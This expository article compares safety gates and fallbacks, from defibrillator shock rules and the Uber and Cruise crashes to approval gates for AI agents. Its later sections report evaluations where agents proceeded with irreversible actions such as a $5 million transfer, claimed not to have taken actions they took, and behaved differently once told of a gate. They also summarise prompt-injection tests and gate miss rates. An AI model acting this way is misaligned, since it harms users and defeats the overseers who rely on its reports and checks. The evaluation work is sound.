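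Repeated votes from one language model are an extreme case of channels with shared causes, so all ten votes in Derner's tests could agree on a wrong answer. This would almost never happen with ten independent channels.

### When a defibrillator should shock

An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decides whether to advise a shock. Doing nothing is safe if the heart is beating normally, but in ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers without pumping blood, and the patient will die without treatment.

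The American Heart Association set performance goals for these devices in 1997. The table lists them as given in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the Powerheart range. The last column gives the maker's results from real rescues between 1999 and 2016.

| Rhythm | Right decision | Goal | Required lower confidence limit | Minimum recordings | Powerheart |
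|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | Over 87% | 200 | Over 93% of 1,035 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | Over 67% | 50 | Over 97% of 58 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | Over 97% | 100 | 100% of 428 |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | No shock | Over 95% | Over 92% | 100 | Over 99% of 1,969 |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | Over 95% | Over 88% | 30 | Over 96% of 965 |

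The confidence limits are one-sided and at the 90% level. They are lower than the goals because they allow for small samples. A device that detects exactly 90% of 200 recordings of ventricular fibrillation has a lower limit of

0.90 − 1.28 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 87.3%.

Passing therefore gives good evidence that the device detects at least 87%, but much weaker evidence that it detects 90%. The same is true of normal rhythm, where a device that makes no mistakes in 100 recordings has a lower limit of 97.7% and would need about 230 recordings without a mistake to raise that limit to 99%. No separate goals exist for children, so *Automated external defibrillator* (2025), a study of cardiac arrest in children, used the general ones.

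The goals differ because the errors do different amounts of harm. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) explains that the 99% goal is meant to prevent a needless shock from disrupting a normal heartbeat. Such a shock can cause cardiac arrest. A device that misses ventricular fibrillation can analyse the rhythm again, usually about two minutes later, though the delay lowers the patient's chance of survival.

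The strict goal also matters because bystanders may attach the device to somebody who has only fainted. Suppose 1,000 people have collapsed and ten need a shock. A device that exactly meets the 90% and 99% goals would shock nine of those ten and about ten of the other 990, so about half its shocks would be mistakes. If it recognised only 95% of the rhythms that need no shock, it would give about 50 mistaken shocks for the same nine correct ones. Among the hospital patients Krauthamer and colleagues use as an example, 23% had a rhythm that needed a shock, so more than 96% of the shocks from a device that met both goals would be correct.

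### Analysing the heart during chest compressions

Chest compressions distort the electrical signal, so rescuers usually have to stop while the defibrillator analyses it. Longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) report on a device that avoids most of these pauses. They studied 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade, all of whom had needed a shock at the first analysis.

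The device analyses the rhythm for 16 seconds while compressions continue. If it detects a rhythm that needs a shock, the rescuer pauses for a second analysis of five seconds, and the device advises a shock only if the second analysis agrees. This is a two-out-of-two vote and, as expected, it reduced both false alarms and correct detections. The first analysis was wrong for 117 of 1,465 recordings that needed no shock, and the second corrected all but three of these errors. Detection of ventricular fibrillation fell from 92.9% to 91.4%.

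Unnecessary second analyses interrupted treatment for a median of 10 seconds, and 28% of the patients who had an analysis during compressions had at least one such interruption. An operator who counted only wrong shocks would miss this harm.

Across all the analyses, including routine ones without compressions, the device detected 94.9% of ventricular fibrillation, with a lower limit of 93.7%. It correctly advised no shock in 99.7% of recordings of asystole and 99.3% of recordings of other rhythms that needed no shock. For normal rhythm, Didon and colleagues report a score and a lower limit of 100%, but from only 16 recordings of 12 patients. Even if all 16 were independent, an exact calculation would put the lower limit at about 87%, so the study provides little evidence that the device meets the strictest of the goals. Some of the researchers work for the device's maker.

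*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) adds abstention to the same task. One neural network produces an answer, and a second, trained to favour that answer, checks it. If the second network's answer differs despite that bias, the system returns "indeterminate". In tests that mixed recorded heart signals with equally strong compression noise, it did so for only 1.07–1.48% of segments. It gave the right answer for at least 99.2% of normal rhythms and 95.4% of other rhythms that needed no shock. It missed the goals when the noise was twice as strong.

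Lim and colleagues count indeterminate results in these scores instead of leaving them out. They point out that another device, cprINSIGHT, gives no decision in about 30% of analyses and that its published accuracy covers only the rest. When Didon and colleagues recalculated that device's results with the undecided cases included, it detected 82% of ventricular fibrillation during compressions, and the follow-up analysis raised this to 95%. The new system's ability to detect ventricular fibrillation remains uncertain because the test included only 41 patients with that rhythm, far short of the 200 recordings required.

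### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers often cannot prove that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely. Runtime assurance avoids the need for that proof by using a monitor that switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when necessary. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this arrangement for aircraft.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which it can do so, called the recoverable states. The complex controller may take any action while the machine is inside that set, but the monitor must switch before the machine leaves it. Safety then depends on the monitor, its sensors and the simple controller, not the complex one.

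The F-16 fighter has had a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

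Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second. By a simplified calculation, an aircraft in a pull-up of this strength follows a curve with a radius of about 1,590 metres and loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 213 metres, before it levels out. The system must start the recovery above that height. The aircraft descends 125 metres every second, so each extra 125 metres of safety margin makes the system intervene a second earlier, when the pilot may still be planning to pull up.

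The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. "Do no harm" comes first because the recovery is a violent manoeuvre close to the ground, and carrying it out on faulty data could cause the crash it is meant to prevent. Avoiding collisions, the system's whole purpose, comes last because pilots would probably switch off a system that often interrupted them needlessly, and it would then prevent no collisions. If a real emergency occurred once in 100,000 flying hours and a needless recovery once in 100, pilots would experience 1,000 needless recoveries for every useful one, some of them in the middle of combat or low-level training.

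This ranking suits an aircraft with a skilled, attentive pilot, but it is much harder to defend when the person in charge is not watching.

### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a street-lit road at night. The car's driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path.

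The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had feared that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently, so it had introduced "action suppression". The system held back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over.

The one-second delay was in effect an experiment, during which the car travelled about 19 metres closer to the pedestrian. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because its design allowed maximum braking only if that could prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

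By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car had about 22 metres left when the system recognised the danger.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Brake at once, within both of Uber's limits | Impact at 30–35 mph |
| Brake at once at Uber's maximum force, with no limit on how quickly it builds up | Impact at 18 mph |
| Brake at once at the 0.92 g that police found the car could achieve | Stop after 21 metres |

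The last two rows are optimistic because real brakes take time to reach full force. But they show that a rule based only on whether a crash is avoidable can leave out a large benefit of braking, since an impact at 18 mph is far less likely to kill than one at 39. By the same kind of calculation, the system could have stopped within its own limits if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. The poor predictions therefore contributed at least as much to the harm as the delay did.

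Uber's design relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency. She was looking down at her phone, and the system gave no alert when action suppression began, so it deferred to her without telling her she had a decision to make. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate oversight and safety procedures among the contributing factors.

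The car also had a simpler safety system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber's system switched off Volvo's whenever Uber's was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Runtime assurance would instead require that the simple system be able to overrule the complex one. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system active during automated driving and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

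### Cruise's move to the kerb

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres), as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

The car's fallback when it could not continue normally was to pull over. According to the recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the driving system had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Clearing the lane can be sensible after a minor side collision. The engineering firm Exponent also found that the car did not detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian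 20 feet*.

A fallback is also an action and needs its own check. Suppose that, after a collision, moving to the kerb gains 1 unit by clearing the road if nobody is under the car, and loses 500 if somebody is. The car should then move only if the probability that nobody is under it is at least 500/501, or about 99.8%. If the car has just hit something and its sensors cannot locate the pedestrian, the probability is far lower than that. The check also has to use different evidence from the original decision, because otherwise one faulty classification can make both wrong.

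Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would keep them stationary in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023). The update corrects the fault that caused the injury, but staying stationary is not always safe either. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire may need to move or let its passengers out at once.

### What the rules require of a fallback

Regulators call a fallback of this kind a minimal risk manoeuvre. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's constant attention. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Under separate rules for an imminent collision, the car may use its full braking power.

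EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to perform emergency manoeuvres that avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to people inside and outside the vehicle. A design like Uber's, which held back full braking once a crash had become unavoidable, would be hard to reconcile with that duty. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash. It may not resume normal operation until an operator or the system's own checks have confirmed that it is safe.

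The Cruise car was also moving to a stable, stationary position out of traffic. A rule that specifies the end state therefore cannot prevent this kind of accident by itself. The manufacturer also has to show that the car can reach that state without hurting anyone.

IEC 61511 also requires engineers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together, such as several units of a plant releasing gas into the same flare at once. This requirement would be useful for fleets of vehicles. One driverless car stopped at a junction may be in a safe state, but a fleet stopped at junctions, as some of Waymo's cars were during the San Francisco power cut, can block the roads that ambulances need.

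## Measuring wrongful action against lost work in AI agents

An operator needs to know how often the gate, the check that decides whether an action runs, allows faulty actions and how often it blocks sound ones. Suppose two gates screen the same 1,000 server changes, of which 800 are sound and 200 are faulty. The lenient gate allows 760 sound changes and 60 faulty ones, while the strict gate allows 480 sound changes and 5 faulty ones.

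| | Bold gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of proposals executed) | 82% | 48.5% |
| False executions per proposal | 6% | 0.5% |
| False executions per execution | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Share of sound changes completed | 95% | 60% |

No single row is enough to judge a gate, because a gate can avoid all false executions by refusing everything, or complete all the sound changes by executing everything.

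Which gate is better depends on the loss from a faulty change. The next table gives the average gain per proposal if a sound change gains 10 units.

| | Faulty change loses 5 | Faulty change loses 90 | Faulty change loses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 7.00 | −10.00 | −192.00 |
| Bold gate | 7.30 | 2.20 | −52.40 |
| Strict gate | 4.78 | 4.35 | −0.20 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict gate does better than the bold one once the loss passes about 51 units. At a loss of 1,000, it does far better, but the company would be better off with no agent at all. Any comparison of gates should therefore include one that never acts. That gate can score above zero, because some benchmarks, including CIVeX's, award points for refusing harmful actions.

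### Error-coverage curves

Each gate in the tables has one fixed threshold. An error-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the threshold varies. To draw it, the tester ranks the proposals from most to least likely to be sound, executes them in that order, and plots the share of executions that are faulty against the share of proposals executed.

If the ranking were perfect, the curve for the 1,000 server changes would stay at zero up to 80% coverage and then rise to 20%. If the ranking were random, the curve would be roughly flat at 20%. At coverage c and error rate e, the average gain per proposal is

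c × [G − e × (G + L)],

where G is the gain from a sound change and L is the loss from a faulty one. For the bold gate at the original stakes, this is 0.82 × (10 − 0.0732 × 100), or 2.2 units.

The bold gate's average error rate of 7.3% is below the break-even rate of 10%, but the extra changes it executes can still lose more than they gain. If it executes everything the strict gate does, the other 335 changes it executes include 55 faulty ones, or 16%. Those changes gain 2,800 units and lose 4,950. The operator should stop lowering the threshold when the next proposal has a 10% chance of being faulty, even if the average error rate is still well below 10%.

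Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, which gives levels of coverage that no operator would choose as much weight as the others. When two curves cross, the gate with the better area can be the worse choice given the operator's stakes.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and scores 70, but also gives 30 wrong answers.

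Under the break-even formula, a test that deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model's score in the example falls to −20, while the cautious model's stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test's instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

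Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is far too low for an agent that loses nine times as much from a mistake as it gains from a success.

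### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* uses pairs of tasks instead of a penalty. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair, while the second is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to proceed. An agent gets credit for the pair only if it completes the first task and, on the second, refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that acts at random with probability q gets both tasks right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

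The tasks run in 42 simulated environments with tools for jobs such as sending email, deleting files and booking travel. An agent can detect five of the eight kinds of problem from the request and the list of tools, and discovers the other three only while working. The last column is the mean across the 17 models.

| When the problem appears | Problem | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Missing detail, such as which order to change | 51% |
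| Before acting | Instruction with several meanings | 39% |
| Before acting | Contradictory requirements | 33% |
| Before acting | Irreversible action with high stakes | 36% |
| Before acting | No suitable tool | 67% |
| While working | Essential tool fails | 56% |
| While working | Sources disagree | 28% |
| While working | New risk, such as a "do not delete" label | 55% |

The models completed an average of 80.6% of the tasks that should have gone ahead, and correctly held back on 59.1% of those that should not. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead without raising the problem. In another 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed that it had not. In 17.8%, it did not take the action but failed to tell the user why, which does no direct harm but may leave the user thinking the job is done.

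The rate of needless refusal is less clear. Models failed 19.4% of the tasks that should have gone ahead, but this figure includes tasks they tried and did not finish, so the refusal rate must be lower.

Many failures happened even though the agent had the information it needed. When the problem appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Models were also no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

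Models with similar paired scores can behave very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks that should have gone ahead, compared with 76.5% for Opus. On the tasks that called for holding back, Gemini did so 65.4% of the time and Opus 79.0%. If both kinds of task are equally common and both kinds of failure equally bad, the models are practically tied. If only one task in ten calls for holding back, Opus is the better choice only when failing to hold back is more than about nine times as bad as leaving a task unfinished.

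Each model attempted each task once, and the confidence intervals on paired scores extend about 5.5 points either way, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. The environments also change only when the agent acts, whereas on a real system another user could make a safe action unsafe halfway through a task.

### A database agent that can withhold its answer

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, tested a gate under explicit penalties. Their agents answer questions about hospital patients by writing database queries. A false execution here is a wrong answer that an agent delivers, which can be an incorrect medication count or a made-up answer to a question that the database cannot answer.

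The gate, called Sentinel, uses two small classifiers trained on records of the agent's earlier work. One estimates whether the database has the data needed to answer the question, and the other estimates whether the agent's answer will be correct. Sentinel can refuse a question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway through, or withhold a finished answer.

A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing an unanswerable question. Refusing an answerable question earns nothing. Song and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 4 or 9 points, so Sentinel should deliver an answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 50%, 80% or 90%. (The exact thresholds are slightly higher because withholding may itself earn a point, but using them changed no score by more than 0.01.)

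The test used 2,101 questions about a set of anonymised intensive-care records. About 3% were unanswerable, so refusing every question scored 0.03.

| Average score per question | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.08 | −1.08 | −3.02 |
| GPT-4o with Sentinel | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | −0.02 | −1.34 | −3.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Sentinel | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
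| Refuse every question | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o alone scored higher than refusing everything at a penalty of 1 but far lower at 4, the same reversal as in the server example. At the penalty where Sentinel improved the score from −3.02 to 0.03, it withheld almost every answer, because its estimate for GPT-4o exceeded 90% on only three questions. Without the last row, this improvement would look like Sentinel's greatest success.

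At a penalty of 1, Sentinel was useful. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 7 of GPT-4o's correct answers and about 22 of its wrong ones. The results for GPT-4o-mini give four points on an error-coverage curve:

| Per 100 questions | Answers delivered | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 84 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 52% |
| Penalty of 1 | 38 | 27.7 | 10.3 | 27% |
| Penalty of 4 | 17 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 14% |
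| Penalty of 9 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 5% |

Stopping the agent early also saved work. At a penalty of 1, it cut 13% of GPT-4o's steps without lowering the score, and up to 28% of the four other models' steps while lowering their scores by no more than 0.01. It cut more steps at higher penalties, but refusing every question would have cut all of them.

The size of the benefit depends on how the answers are marked. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. Under the benchmark's own stricter marking, Sentinel's advantage over refusing everything fell from about 0.21 to 0.03 for GPT-4o at a penalty of 1, and Sentinel did worse than refusing everything at a penalty of 4. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results do not show that current models are too unreliable for high-stakes questions.

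### Published error rates for automatic approval

In Anthropic's first figures, Claude Code's gate let through 17% of overreaching actions. The sample had only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also reported that the gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

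In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the gate with human reviewers. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of their permission requests with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the gate blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

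This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they approve requests all day. But a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how often the testers or the gate refused requests needlessly.

Adding a person after the gate would probably help little, since the testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the gate missed. They refused 15% of the commands it caught, so the ones it missed may have been harder for people to recognise too.

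Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode and may have used automatic approval for different kinds of work.

A gate's error rates can be very different on other cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the gate missed 81% of overreaching actions and blocked about 20% of harmless ones. Operators should therefore measure a gate on the kinds of action their own agents propose.

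### How little zero failures can prove

A gate that fails each independent test with probability p passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A gate with no failures in 100 tests could still have a failure rate of 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

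The tests also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent reads. The evaluators ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with automatic approval switched on, and none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. For each model, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.42% on the attack success rate if all 720 attempts are independent.

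Ten runs of the same attack are likely to give similar results, however. If a group of m related tests has a correlation of ρ between results, n tests provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131, and the upper limit rises to 2.3%. If every run of a scenario always gives the same result, they count as 72, and the limit is 4.2%.

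Even the 4.2% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. The result is also weak evidence about the gate, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts without the gate. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the gate to prevent.

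Test inputs can be related even when none are exact repeats. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether gates respect limits on an agent's permissions. Its 160 inputs come from 40 scenarios, each with four versions of those permissions, and the paper notes that its counts refer to inputs, not independent scenarios. If a gate made no mistakes on all 160, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1.9% if the inputs were independent, but 7.5% if only the scenarios were independent.

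Song and colleagues allowed for this problem when they calculated Sentinel's advantage over refusing everything. Their 2,101 questions came from only 41 templates, so they resampled whole templates instead of single questions. For GPT-4o at a penalty of 1, the 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 0.31. Treating every question as independent would have made the interval about a third as wide, which means the questions gave roughly as much information as 200 independent ones.

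### Predicting a stricter gate from old logs

An operator who wants to change a gate usually has thousands of records from the current one. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine how much the operator can learn from those records about the new gate before switching it on.

Suppose the current gate lets every command through, and the new one would end a task at the first command with a high risk score. The operator can replay each logged task up to the point where the new gate would end it. If the new gate would never end the task, the operator keeps the logged result. Otherwise, the operator counts the task as unfinished and also counts any harm that occurred before that point.

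A log can be used to estimate how much harm a new gate would prevent only if it records when the harm occurred. Suppose the gate would have stopped 200 of 1,000 logged tasks, and harm occurred in 40 of those 200. If the log doesn't show whether the harm came before or after the stopping point, the gate might have prevented anywhere from none to all 40 cases. More records without timing would not settle the question. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with an agent working in a simulated command line, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm by a factor of up to 2.5.

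A gate that refuses a command and lets the agent try something else is harder to assess, because the log does not include what the agent would have done after the refusal. For two such gates, a log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to adopt either one. Zhao and colleagues then restored the saved state of each task that a gate would have interrupted and ran only the remainder. These reruns led to the same decisions as live tests and predicted the rate of harm to within 1.5 percentage points. They used half as many calls to the agent as a live test would have needed, although Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that test only afterwards.

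The replay also assumes that the agent behaves the same way until the new gate intervenes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in advance, the predictions no longer matched the live results.
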